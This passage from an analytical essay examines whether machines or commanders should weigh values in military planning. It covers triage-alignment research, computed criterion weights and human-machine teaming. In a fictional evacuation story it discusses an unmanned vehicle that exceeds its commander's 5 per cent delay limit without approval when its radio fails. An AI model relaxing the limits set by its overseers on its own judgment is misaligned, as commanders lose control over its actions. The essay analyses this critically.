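Developers could train a program on past commanders' choices, and it might then predict the next commander's quite well. That would turn judgment into a prediction task, which is a serious weakness in this part of the argument. The best answer is probably that the record is small, because few commanders face many such choices, and that it preserves old mistakes along with old values, as American wartime spending on tanks and infantry apparently did.

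Aims also change during a war. Suppose that, in the invented assault on a town, the government agrees to a ceasefire that starts in 36 hours. The predictions for the three plans stay the same, but only the quick assault now finishes in time, so speed is worth far more. If the government has also agreed to hand the town back, speed is worth almost nothing. Someone has to know what the war is for to tell which case applies. But a commander could type in new weights, so changing aims are a stronger argument against leaving a machine to run on old weights than against using machines at all.

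The argument from authority still holds after both replies. Goldfarb and Lindsay call defining the utility function, meaning the objectives and the limits on force, the consummate act of judgment, and they treat it as a matter of political preferences and moral values. Lindsay illustrates this with a model in which two states bargain under the threat of war. A state can seek more power, lower costs, more influence or less uncertainty, but it can't have all of these in full. If it wants more influence, for example, it will probably have to accept a greater risk of war. The model takes the state's priorities as given, so it can't be used to calculate them. Someone entitled to act for the state has to choose them, and the choice commits people who may die for it. A program could arrive at the same priorities without having the right to impose them.

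### The British version

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (2018) divides the work similarly, but on more practical grounds. It is a concept note meant to guide how British forces develop up to 2035, rather than settled doctrine. Its rule of thumb is that the clearer a task's rules and measures are, the easier it is to automate. The mental effort a task takes is a poor guide, since accounting and insurance estimates are proving easier to automate than waiting on tables. The ministry expects people to stay longest in jobs that depend on reading a situation, such as an assault in a city where a soldier must tell whether someone holding a gun is a combatant or a child who has picked it up.

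This rule gives less protection than it seems to when applied to weights, because a weighted sum is one of the easiest tasks to codify. The hard part is deciding whether to give life a weight of 0.20 or 0.35 in a particular town in a particular week, and once someone has decided, a machine can apply that number indefinitely.

The ministry holds that people assess risk in context and that risk "will remain a human responsibility". It says this in discussing mission command, the practice of giving subordinates an aim and leaving them freedom in how to achieve it. Commanders are to balance what machines offer, such as speed and numbers, against the risk of relying on them, and to change how much they delegate as circumstances change. This position assigns a duty to people. It does not depend on codifying anything, and it could stand even if machines came to assess risk well.

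The ministry also warns against automating everything possible and leaving the rest to people, which it expects to produce systems that are cheap but less resilient and less effective. Some of the reasons it gives elsewhere in the note are that automated systems tend to hand over a problem at moments of high stress, to a person who has not been following it, and that people lose skills they do not practise and struggle to stay attentive while monitoring a machine.

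A headquarters might automate proposing, predicting and scoring, and leave the weights to the commander because nobody could automate them. He would first see the plans as columns of scores with six blank boxes for the weights. He would know less about the plans than an officer who had sat through the war game, and would be badly prepared to weight the scores. The ministry's warning suggests involving him earlier, in choosing the criteria and watching how each plan fails, even where the software could do this without him.

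Some of the ministry's evidence for human-machine teams is weaker. The ministry describes a 2005 chess competition in which two amateurs with three computers beat grandmasters and more powerful machines. That was two decades ago, and every player had the same aim of winning. The result suggests that people could then improve a computer's search for good moves, but it is not evidence about who should choose aims.

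### Whether machines cannot judge values or should not

Supporters of this view sometimes argue that machines are unable to judge values, and sometimes that machines should not do so however able they become. Goldfarb and Lindsay were writing about ability in 2020 when they said that machines lack any understanding of why their predictions matter, as was Lindsay in 2024 when he said that AI cannot decide what is worth killing and dying for. Lindsay also argues that priorities come from outside the model, but this applies equally to a human analyst who uses the model, so it can't show that machines are less able than people.

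Other papers make stronger claims about what AI cannot do. Johnson, in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues that AI cannot reliably even help people understand the strategic environment. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article about the American staff procedure, treats human judgment as indispensable because AI leaves out moral, human and contextual factors.

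Lindsay has at times been less categorical. He told Georgia Tech in 2022 that armies had automated action and data collection and were now automating prediction. He asked when they would automate judgment, or whether parts of it could never be automated. The economic argument is limited here because readily available prediction makes judgment more valuable whether people or machines supply it. If machines could supply judgment just as readily, people would have no part of the decision left to take on.

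The claim that machines should not set values is about who has the authority to set them, so better machines would not refute it. But if machines weigh outcomes more consistently than people do, as advocates of a larger machine role argue, an army that reserves the weighing for people may be accepting worse weights so that a person can answer for them. Many officers would accept that trade-off. The British ministry seems less certain. It allows that some highly automated weapons might one day be better at complying with proportionality, the rule in the law of war against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. A state might then find it difficult to justify not using them.

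A commander's authority over the weights also protects less than it first appears to, because he can exercise it by approving weights that a program drafted, as he already does with weights his staff drafted. The protection then depends on whether he really considers them. The ministry warns that AI could filter information until only one choice looks rational, leaving him with the "illusion of a human made decision".

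### What newer machines change

Much of the argument that machines cannot weigh values is based on the machines of 2018 to 2022. Goldfarb and Lindsay treated machine learning as prediction and denied that its recent progress had brought it closer to automating the human mind. The ministry limited its note to narrow AI, meaning programs optimised for specific tasks, and stated that its assumptions would no longer hold as artificial general intelligence approached. These descriptions fit language models poorly. Their basic training is to predict text, so they are still prediction machines in the broad sense. But a planner who asks one to weight the six values will usually get six numbers and a page of reasons, even though the model wasn't built for that task. This answer has the form of a judgment, whether or not it is one.

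Lindsay (2023) discusses newer systems, including ChatGPT, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* and keeps his position, arguing that commercial AI succeeds with the help of institutions that war may not provide. This is a good reason to doubt a program's predictions in battle, but a weaker reason to doubt the weights it suggests to a staff planning in peacetime, with orderly data and time to argue.

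In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) writes that he is suspicious of the excitement about general AI, and that definitions of the term range from human-level intelligence to a new form of superintelligent life. The complaint is fair, but the lack of an agreed definition is a problem for the British note. The note's assumptions expire as general AI approaches, so the UK Ministry of Defence needs some way to recognise that approach, and there is no agreement on what to look for. The ministry lists no update to the note since May 2018.

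### Judgment already inside the software

Other critics agree that people should weigh the values but doubt that this work can be kept separate from the machine's. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes AI as pushing elements of judgment, along with sensing and targeting, deeper into the system. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief, treats agency as distributed between people and systems, which makes it hard to say where the human share begins.

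Suppose, for example, that software labels buildings "empty" or "occupied", and estimates a 30 per cent chance that one of them has families inside. The commander sees "empty" if the developer set the cut-off at 50 per cent, and "occupied" if the developer set it at 10 per cent. The estimate is a prediction, but the right cut-off depends on how much worse it is to kill a family than to let the fighters go. With the payoffs of +10 and −30 used earlier, a strike is worthwhile only when the chance of families is below 25 per cent. A commander who trusts the label under the 50 per cent cut-off will therefore order some strikes that are wrong by his own values.

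Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, use the term "delegated infopolitik" for political and ethical choices built into a system's design, where commanders cannot see them. They also argue that armies can't set judgment aside until they need it, because officers develop it by making decisions. If software prepares every decision, the next generation of commanders will have less judgment to contribute. They want officers to record their reasoning, practise challenging the software and keep a way of working without it. The argument relies heavily on Clausewitz, the nineteenth-century theorist of war, and only long-term measurement could show whether officers' judgment declines.

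Other critics ask whose values are built into the software. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) objects to a model of war that treats everything as calculable and puts efficiency above all else, and suggests that this model can serve as a cover for institutional power. Expressed as a weighted sum, such a model gives speed and cost a heavy weight before any commander sees it. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026) makes the harsher charge that corporate software turns combat judgment into a commodity and keeps just enough procedural human control to deflect responsibility.

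Goldfarb and Lindsay partly anticipated these criticisms. They wrote in 2020 that the open question for any AI is who makes the judgments behind it, and when. They also feared that as judgment spread through an organisation, everyone would be responsible and so no one would be. If their argument from authority is right, it applies to the engineer who sets a 50 per cent cut-off as well as to the commander who reads the label, so someone entitled to set the army's priorities should also have approved the cut-off.

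## The view that values can be stated in advance and given to machines

A commander can keep authority over how values are weighed without being present each time a machine weighs them. Before an operation, for example, she could state how much danger to a pilot each type of target justifies, and software could use her answer in every engagement. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect most decisions in war to be too unpredictable for this method, but its supporters think it can cover many more decisions than that. They also argue that a machine that must act in seconds needs its trade-offs stated beforehand.

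### The pilot's four steps

DeWees, Umphres and Tung (2021), in *Machine Learning and Life-and-Death Decisions on the Battlefield*, take the case of a fighter pilot hunting surface-to-air missiles. All three were serving officers in the US Air Force. They break her choice into four steps:

1. She lists her alternatives. She can attack from long range, which is safer, or go in close, which is riskier but more likely to succeed.
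2. She defines the possible results. She destroys the missile system or fails to, and she survives or dies, which makes four results.
3. She estimates how likely each result is under each alternative.
4. She values each result in a single unit. To do this she has to weigh destroying the missile system against her own life, the lives of the enemy crew and the lives of any bystanders.

The rest is arithmetic. She multiplies the value of each result by its probability, adds up the products for each alternative and picks the one with the higher total.

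Pilots do not do this sum in the cockpit, and DeWees and colleagues do not think they should. But a machine can act quickly only if all four steps can be reduced to numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that a close attack destroys the missile system 90 per cent of the time and the pilot dies 12 per cent of the time, while a long-range attack destroys it 60 per cent of the time and she dies 2 per cent of the time. The close attack adds 30 percentage points to the chance of success and 10 to the chance of her death. It is the better choice only if her death is given less than three times the weight of destroying the missile system.

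DeWees and colleagues would give machines the first three steps, with occasional human help, and keep the fourth for people. This is close to Goldfarb and Lindsay's division of labour, except that DeWees and colleagues think people can do the fourth step before the battle and build the result into the machine's utility function. The machine would then work at its own speed, using the commander's values.

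In an example from DeWees and colleagues, a commander gives 1,000 points to destroying an enemy aircraft carrier and −500 to losing a fighter jet. She should then be indifferent between destroying one carrier without loss and destroying two carriers but losing two fighters, since both total 1,000. If she strongly prefers one, the points are wrong and she should change them. The researchers want developers to show commanders many realistic choices like this, so that commanders can correct their numbers before a machine uses them.

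This is a good answer to the worry that commanders will make up numbers on the spot, as long as the practice choices resemble the ones the machine will later face. The carrier example shows how easily they may differ. Its points count the loss of the twentieth fighter the same as the loss of the first, although a force that has lost nineteen may no longer be able to defend itself. This is the usual weakness of an additive model, and a commander who had practised only on losses of one or two aircraft would not notice it.

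DeWees and colleagues also claim that recorded trade-offs would convey a leader's values better than the most careful rules of engagement, and would let subordinates, and perhaps machines, act when they cannot reach her. They offer no test of this. They acknowledge that the scheme asks a lot of commanders, who would have to put in writing that a target is worth a 12 per cent chance of a particular person's death. If commanders refuse, DeWees and colleagues expect the scheme to fail.

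### Copying a medic's priorities

People's choices reveal something about their trade-offs even when they can't or won't state them. In the Moment, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA announced in 2022, tries to measure how a person makes hard decisions and then set an AI system to decide the same way. Its main test case is triage, which means deciding which casualties to treat first. DARPA (2022) planned to spend two years on small military units and another eighteen months on mass-casualty events. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked for algorithms that could take over such decisions with no human involved, which goes beyond decision support.

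Hu, Ray and colleagues built the programme's first public dataset, in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024). They drew on earlier research and on interviews with triage experts to pick six attributes of a decision-maker:

- protocol focus, or how closely the person sticks to standard procedure
- fairness
- risk aversion
- continuing care, or staying with a patient whose treatment has begun
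- moral desert, or favouring patients who are less to blame
- utilitarianism, or doing the most good overall

The dataset has 62 scenarios, each with background, a question and several answers. The researchers labelled the answers as showing a high or low level of an attribute, such as risk aversion. A cautious medic and a bold one should pick different answers, and neither is wrong.

The simplest way to steer a language model towards one of these profiles is to describe the profile in the prompt. *DecisionFlow* (2025) uses twelve written descriptions, one for the high end and one for the low end of each attribute. *ALIGN* (2025) shows the effect in a scenario where the casualties include a thief and someone who tried to stop him. A model prompted for high moral desert prioritizes the person who tried to stop the thief, giving that person's greater "moral merit" as the reason.

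Prompting works less well when the profile conflicts with the model's biases. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) found that prompted models matched low targets poorly because they were implicitly biased toward answers that scored high. In the paper's alternative, the model only rates each option on each attribute, with a few rated examples for comparison. A separate formula then picks the option whose ratings are closest to the target. This method did better than prompting on both datasets in the paper and was about as accurate for low targets as for high ones.

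The closest-match rule differs from a weighted sum because a higher rating is not necessarily better and the profile contains no trade-off rate. Suppose a medic's profile is 0.7 on moral desert and 0.2 on concern for her own safety. One option rates 0.9 and 0.6, and another rates 0.5 and 0.1. Both are 0.2 away from her on moral desert, but the second is much closer on safety, so the system picks it. However, an ordinary distance formula treats a gap of 0.2 as equally serious on every attribute, which in effect gives the attributes equal weight, though the medic never specified that.

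The most detailed results from people who might use such a system are in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, a set of slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues on the programme's evaluation team. By then the list of attributes had changed. It covered merit focus (how far patients' responsibility for the situation affects their priority), affiliation focus (favouring one's own unit), personal safety, and whether the medic searches for more casualties or stays with the current ones. Fairness and protocol focus were no longer separate attributes. The researchers choose the attributes before they measure any medic, and that choice is itself a judgment about what may count in triage.

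The team recruited 75 military medical staff, most of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. Each participant answered scenarios that measured the four attributes, then saw the decisions of several AI systems, including one set to a profile close to the participant's own, one set to a distant profile and a baseline with no set profile. An alignment score measured how closely each system's decisions matched the participant's. Participants rated how much they trusted each system and chose which of two they would rather delegate to.

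Steering made the aligned systems match their targets better than the baseline did on all four attributes, and on combined profiles taken from real participants. Alignment had a real but small effect on trust. The correlation was 0.22 when the systems matched one attribute and 0.23 when they matched several, so differences in alignment account for about 5 per cent of the differences in trust. The result for delegation looks stronger. Each extra unit of alignment multiplied the odds of preferring the aligned system to the baseline by 2.75, and people whom the slides call "delegators" chose the aligned system 85 per cent of the time.

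That last figure supports only a limited conclusion, because McVay and colleagues do not define delegators and the choice was between two AI systems. A medic who would rather make every decision herself still had to pick one. People can also trust an AI without fully delegating to it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), which did not study triage, found that people fully delegated in only 12.2 per cent of 392 trials, and kept some control in 79.3 per cent of the trials where they reported high trust. The slides therefore support the claim that people prefer a machine that resembles them to one that doesn't, but they do not show whether resemblance makes a medic hand over a decision she would otherwise have kept.

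A British trial may help with this. In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) used DARPA's methods with military medics at two bases, first on computers and then in virtual reality. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the medics reviewed decisions by a "lead medic" whose priorities either matched or clashed with theirs, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. Dstl told them only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. This design separates the effect of shared values from the medics' feelings about machines, but it also means the trial can't show whether they would delegate to something they knew was a machine. When Dstl described the trial in March 2026, it gave no results.

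A more basic problem is that people may trust a machine because it agrees with them, whether or not it is right. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study run for the programme with 263 civilians. The odds of a participant giving a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI's triage decisions matched their own. Explanations helped most when the participant already agreed with the AI. None of the participants had medical training, so their trust can't have been a sign that the AI's decisions were good.

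DARPA's reasoning suggests that matching an expert whom others trust is a reasonable goal, because the programme deals with decisions on which experts disagree and there may be no right answer. I'm inclined to accept this only for real ties. Dstl describes affiliation focus as a way to settle such ties, a preference for someone from a similar military background when the injuries are comparable. When the injuries are not comparable, the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to decide who is treated first, and a system set to a strongly partisan profile could break that rule by following its profile. A developer could prevent this by letting the profile choose only among options that are medically equal.

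Responsibility is harder to settle. DeWees and colleagues say it lies with the decision-maker as long as someone can trace the trade-offs back to her. A commander who writes down 1,000 points for a carrier has clearly stated how she values it, but a medic who answered some test scenarios has made no such statement and may not know what profile the researchers inferred from her answers. She should at least be able to see and correct the profile before a machine uses it in her name. Even then, it would be risky to let the machine decide everything. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) proves that delegating every kind of decision to an AI is rational only if its values match one's own almost perfectly. Sorting casualties in one familiar type of incident requires a much looser match, which is a reason to approve each profile for a named task.

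### Weights computed from simulations

No commander could judge every ethical choice in a very large number of simulations, so Akay and colleagues compute the weights for those choices from how much each criterion varies.

They run each option through many simulated situations and record its score on each criterion every time. The variance of those scores shows how much they jump around from one situation to the next. For option m and criterion r, they first work out what share of the criterion's total variance belongs to that option:

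p(m, r) = variance(m, r) ÷ Σᵢ variance(i, r)

They then calculate the entropy of these shares, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over the options, and turn the entropies into weights that add up to 1:

E(r) = −Σᵢ p(i, r) log₂ p(i, r)

w(r) = E(r) ÷ Σⱼ E(j)

The numerical case from Akay and colleagues is a synthetic test of an autonomous weapon that faces an approaching armoured column. The two criteria are force protection, which represents the military advantage of engaging, and proportionality, which represents how far ethical considerations permit it. The test ranks two scenarios by how favourable it would be to use the weapon in each. The researchers first asked an expert for his or her own shares. They then drew 300 random samples for each combination of scenario and criterion, in place of real simulations.

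| | Force protection | Proportionality |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1: mean score (variance) | 15 (7.0) | 4 (1.0) |
| Scenario 2: mean score (variance) | 8 (2.5) | 10 (4.0) |
| Scenario 1's share of the variance | 0.74 | 0.20 |
| Expert's share for scenario 1 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Besides the entropy formula, they try two others. One compares the simulated shares p with the expert's shares q, and gives a criterion more weight the further apart they are:

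D(r) = Σᵢ p(i, r) log [p(i, r) ÷ q(i, r)]

The other is meant to show how informative a criterion is compared with the rest, without human input:

G(r) = E(r) − Σⱼ≠ᵣ (1 − E(j))

In both cases they again divide by the total to get weights.

| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Scenario 1 total | Scenario 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
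| Distance from the expert | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |
| Comparison with other criteria | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |

Scenario 1 ranks first under the two methods that use only data, but Scenario 2 ranks first when the expert's figures are included. Akay and colleagues conclude that human judgment matters.

The entropy formula does the opposite of what was intended. A criterion is supposed to get less weight if its variance is similar for every option, because it then does little to tell the options apart. But entropy is highest when the shares are equal, so the formula gives such a criterion the most weight. This happens in the paper's own example, where the two variances for force protection (7.0 and 2.5) are closer in proportion than the two for proportionality (1.0 and 4.0), and force protection gets the larger weight. A simple correction is to replace E(r) with 1 − E(r). The weights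 then become about 0.38 for force protection and 0.62 for proportionality, the totals become about 8.2 and 9.2, and scenario 2 wins. So the first method's ranking depends on what looks like a reversed formula.

The third method has a different fault, which is that it always gives the criteria equal weights, whatever the simulation results. This is because G(r) simplifies to the sum of all the entropies minus the number of other criteria, which is the same for every criterion.

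The method that uses the expert doesn't record what the expert thinks is important, either, because it gives weight to disagreement between the expert and the simulation. If the expert had given 0.20 for proportionality instead of 0.10, matching the simulation exactly, proportionality would have had a weight of zero and scenario 1 would have won by 15 to 8. An expert who agrees with the simulation on proportionality therefore can't use this formula to say that it matters a great deal.

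Even if all three formulas were repaired, the idea behind them would be doubtful, as a remark about casualties shows. Akay and colleagues write that if casualties stay high in all scenarios, so that they vary little, they contribute less to the decision and should weigh less. If about 80 people would die under every plan, deaths won't help anyone choose between the plans, but the scores already reflect this, because on a fixed scale nearly equal scores add nearly equal amounts to each total. Cutting the weight as well changes the rate at which lives are traded against other goals. If the weight on lives falls from 0.20 to 0.05 and the weight on speed stays the same, each death counts for a quarter as many hours of delay as before, only because casualties were high in every scenario.

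In the earlier example of swing weighting, a smaller weight was right because the staff had stretched the scale to fit the plans. Akay and colleagues assume scales that a person has approved beforehand, so this reason for a smaller weight does not apply.

Variance across situations can also miss large differences between plans. Imagine that one plan costs about 90 lives in every simulated situation and another about 10. Deaths hardly vary within either plan, so by the reasoning of the casualties remark they should weigh little, although they are the main thing that separates the two. (The published entropy formula wouldn't apply the remark anyway. It uses only shares, so the overall size of the variance cancels out, and casualties that vary equally little under every plan would get the highest possible weight.)

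Akay and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They accept that weights from data differ from a person's view of importance, but reply that people exercise judgment before and after the simulations. Beforehand, a person designs the ethical measures and approves what each one represents and its range, so a more important criterion can have a longer scale. Afterwards, the commander picks from a few remaining options and judges any principle that nobody could measure.

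The first half of this reply fails because the computed weights change the approved scales. If a commander has approved scales on which one point of force protection equals one point of proportionality, the entropy weights make a point of force protection worth 1.15 points of proportionality, and the expert-based weights make it worth about 0.07. The final choice is a better safeguard because it lets a commander reject a bad option, but the commander can't choose a good option that the weights removed during the simulations. Akay and colleagues also suggest that an autonomous system could use the same method to decide whether to fire, with or without a person's prior view. No person would then make the final choice.

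Variance could still be useful for deciding where to run more simulations, because a criterion that varies widely from case to case needs closer study. A simpler way to reduce the work of setting weights is for the commander to state a set of trade-off rates once, as DeWees and colleagues propose, and for the computer to apply it a million times. The computer could also repeat the runs with two or three other defensible sets and report which options remain acceptable under all of them.

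### A vehicle that asks about risk

Hussein Abbass, who helped to write that paper, is also one of the authors of a 2026 book chapter in which the machine asks the commander about his priorities when it needs them. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, set out the idea in a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander uses an unmanned ground vehicle. Its console asks for his appetite for risk and his preferences, and offers three routes:

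| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | Fastest | Easiest for the enemy to detect, and may draw fire onto the rest of the unit |
| Under trees | Partly hidden | Debris may block the way |
| Steep, narrow terrain | Best hidden | Slow, and may exhaust the vehicle's energy |

The commander sees figures for each route, including the expected time and the chances of detection and breakdown. He can adjust the settings to see, for example, how more speed affects the chance of detection. He picks the route under the trees and tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed. If a deviation would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify him and make a recommendation.

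Hepworth and colleagues call this "human command, AI-supported control". They base it on mission command, with the vehicle as the subordinate. Like choosing among finished plans, it has a clear advantage over assigning points months earlier, because the commander states his priorities with a real casualty and real routes in front of him. He still depends on the vehicle for the three routes and all the figures, and an order to put concealment ahead of speed does not specify how many minutes the vehicle should spend to avoid a slightly higher chance of detection. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to translate such an intent into a form a machine can act on, and that researchers have not yet defined what it would mean for a machine to understand it, let alone measured such understanding.

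The story contains the hardest case for this approach. Dust makes the vehicle easier to spot, so it slows down. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey, which stays within the limit. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, but the message fails to get through, and the vehicle starts the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour when the vehicle is already partway round, and approves it.

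His approval came too late to affect whether the vehicle went. When the radio failed, the vehicle could not both keep to the limit and fulfil the mission's purpose, so it relaxed the limit. This meant weighing values, which people were supposed to have finished doing before it set off. Hepworth and colleagues answer that a good human subordinate would have done the same, and that mission command exists for moments when a subordinate cannot ask for orders. They add that the vehicle's actions can still be inspected afterwards. With a wounded man on board, stopping would not have been neutral either.

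The answer is persuasive for this detour, partly because the stakes are low. On an hour's journey, the difference between 5 and 7 per cent is 72 seconds, the soldier is stable and the detour keeps the vehicle hidden. Few commanders would object. A detour that added 40 per cent, or that saved the soldier but led the enemy to the rest of the unit, would be a much better test of whether a machine should be free to relax its orders. In those cases, approval afterwards would do very little for anyone who had been hurt.

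Commanders could prepare for some of this. Hepworth and colleagues mention Devitt's earlier proposal for directives, modelled on those patients write to control their medical care, that would limit what an autonomous system may do across a range of scenarios. For the evacuation, one more line would have been enough, such as permission to add up to 10 per cent if the vehicle can't reach the commander. But the commander would have had to foresee a blocked track and a dead radio happening together. A stated exchange rate between minutes of delay and the risk of detection would have covered that combination and many others he hadn't imagined, provided he was willing to let the vehicle act on it.

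## The view that machines should do more of the weighing

Plans to state values in advance still use the commander's judgment as the standard a machine must match. Some military writers doubt that it should be the standard. They argue that officers are slow, inconsistent and biased, and that software will outdo them at more and more of the work of command.

### Testing commanders as if they were machines

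Keith Dear, a former Royal Air Force intelligence officer with a doctorate in experimental psychology, has argued since at least 2018 that machines should do more of the weighing. That year, in *A Very British AI Revolution in Intelligence is Needed*, he predicted that algorithms would test commanders' judgment, using far more detailed knowledge of past wars than any person has. Commanders might end up watching the software and stepping in only when something went wrong. In *More Science, Less Art*, Dear describes "military judgement" as the mental shortcuts and biases that officers pick up in earlier conflicts. Subordinates can hardly challenge these biases, because questioning the plan seems like questioning the commander.

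His remedy is for commanders to write down their evidence and assumptions in a form that events could prove wrong. This works better for predictions than for weights, because no event can prove that a death was worth 55 minutes. But a written weight would at least let a junior officer question the number without challenging the general personally.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (2019), Dear expects machines to outperform people in so many areas that people will have to take themselves out of the loop. In a slide presentation the same year, *The Science of Information Warfare*, he wrote more bluntly that "Human-Machine teaming is only a short-term answer." In chess, one of his examples, teams of people and computers kept beating computers alone for years, but by 2018 he thought the human partners were adding errors. If so, the 2005 chess competition that the UK Ministry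 of Defence cites in favour of teams is out-of-date evidence.

Dear proposed a test in his evidence to the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023). People and machines would face the same scenarios, and researchers would count how often each attacked something they should have spared or spared something they should have attacked. If the machine made fewer errors of both kinds, he said, it would be unethical not to delegate to it. He imagined a bereaved parent suing the ministry for leaving the decision to a person. The inquiry was about weapons, but the same reasoning could apply to software that ranks plans.

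The test works well when there is a right answer, such as whether a building is a barracks or a school, but less well when the machine makes fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Suppose an officer wrongly strikes 4 of 100 civilian buildings and misses 10 of 100 military ones, while the machine strikes 2 and misses 20. Choosing between them requires deciding how much weight to give each kind of error. Dear also listed proportionality among the things a machine could be tested on, but to test that, examiners would first have to agree on how many civilian deaths are excessive.

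Courtney Bowman of Palantir, the company behind the Maven platform, told the same committee that value judgments belong to moral human agents and that nobody knows how to program such judgments into a system. Commercial interest does not explain Bowman's disagreement with Dear, who was speaking in a personal capacity but worked for Fujitsu at the time, which was also developing military AI.

### Why adding a person may not help

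Andrew Hill and Steve Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, attack the idea that people and machines do best together. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory* (2024), Hill and Gerras set out the reasoning behind American policy in four steps:

1. People have valuable decision-making abilities that machines lack.
2. Machines have valuable decision-making abilities that people lack.
3. Together they have more abilities than either has alone.
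4. Therefore they will perform better together than either would alone.

Hill and Gerras also doubt the first step, but they mainly object that the fourth doesn't follow from the third. An officer who catches one bad recommendation in fifty adds something the machine lacks, but if checking delays the other forty-nine until they are out of date, the team still does worse than the machine.

They expect this to happen in high-intensity war, where more sensors, more autonomous systems and denser networks create decisions faster than people can make them, and nobody can slow the pace. Officers then improvise, like the two women in the television comedy that the title refers to, who hide the chocolates they can't wrap in time. Officers may bundle many recommendations into one approval, accept recommendations without checking them, or change the software's settings without permission.

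Each of these shortcuts also changes who does the weighing. A commander who approves forty strikes as a bundle has not weighed civilian deaths against military gain for each one. An officer who switches to a shorter summary to save time may overlook the effects on liberty or morale entirely.

Hill and Gerras quote users of Lavender, an AI system that Israel has reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. One said 36,000 targets were waiting, and another said he spent 20 seconds on each. One person would need 200 hours to review them all at that speed, or 6,000 hours at ten minutes per target. The quotations are good evidence that human approval can become a formality, but they do not show that the software would have chosen well by itself. The essay includes no test comparing a machine alone with a machine and a person.

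Such tests exist outside the military. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI at the task, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This supports Hill and Gerras's doubt about the fourth step. But judging who did better requires a measure of performance, and there is no agreed measure for weights.

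Hill and Gerras also suggest that an AI designed to be sensitive to human risk might choose more compassionately than a person using an AI built only for decision support. They cite research by Shane Schweitzer and others in which people judged job applicants to be less human when told that an algorithm, rather than a human analyst, had selected them. Commanders might come to see people on a computer's target list in a similar way, though hiring is very different from war. Any compassion would still come from the AI's designers, who would have to decide how much risk to soldiers or the mission it should accept to spare a civilian.

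### Experts against simple formulas

The companion essay, *Meat Versus Machines* (2024), is about whether human intuition deserves its reputation. Gerras and Hill discuss claims that people have spiritual access to truth, that evolution gave them good instincts, and that experience makes them experts. They reject the spiritual claim as untestable and regard evolved instincts as useful but full of bias.

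Gerras and Hill's case against experts draws on Paul Meehl, a psychologist who compared professionals' predictions with statistical ones and found that even crude statistics did at least as well. Experts also tend to reach different conclusions when they see the same data twice. Gerras and Hill accept Daniel Kahneman's view that expert intuition deserves trust only where the environment is predictable, the expert can practise repeatedly, and feedback is quick and clear, all of which are rare in war.

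Robyn Dawes, another psychologist, showed how crude the statistics could be. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared people's predictions with several weighted sums of the same information. In one, the weights were random except that each had the right sign, so better exam results always counted in a student's favour. In another, the weights were all equal. A third used weights fitted to people's past predictions. The table gives the correlation between each set of predictions and what happened, where 1 would be perfect.

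| Prediction | People | Formula fitted to the people | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether patients were psychotic or neurotic | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Equal weights and random weights both beat the people every time. People were still useful for choosing what information to include and knowing whether higher values were better or worse, but they were poor at combining the information.

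A planner shouldn't infer from Dawes's results that weights hardly matter and that a machine may as well use equal ones. Dawes could check every formula against a known outcome. A planner can check a casualty forecast the same way, but no outcome shows how important casualties are relative to delay.

Another reason for caution is mathematical. Changing the weights makes little difference when the criteria rise and fall together, as exam results and school grades usually do. Suppose two criteria have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5. Totals calculated with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 then have a correlation of about 0.97 with totals calculated with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, so both sets of weights rank the options almost identically. If the criteria instead have a correlation of −0.8, so that one tends to fall as the other rises, the correlation between the totals drops to about 0.64. Military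 plans often involve conflicting criteria like these. In the invented assault on a town, the faster plans kill more people, so the choice of plan depends on the weights.

Simple formulas can still help with decisions about values if people decide how much each value counts. Hammond and Adelman (1976), in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment*, describe a dispute in Denver over which bullets the police should carry. Ballistics experts rated bullets on stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders, while officials and citizens considered how much each factor should count. The three factors received equal weight, and the city adopted a bullet with a high combined score. The formula kept the technical ratings separate from the value judgments, but people had to accept equal weights as a fair compromise.

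### Insensitivity to the number of lives

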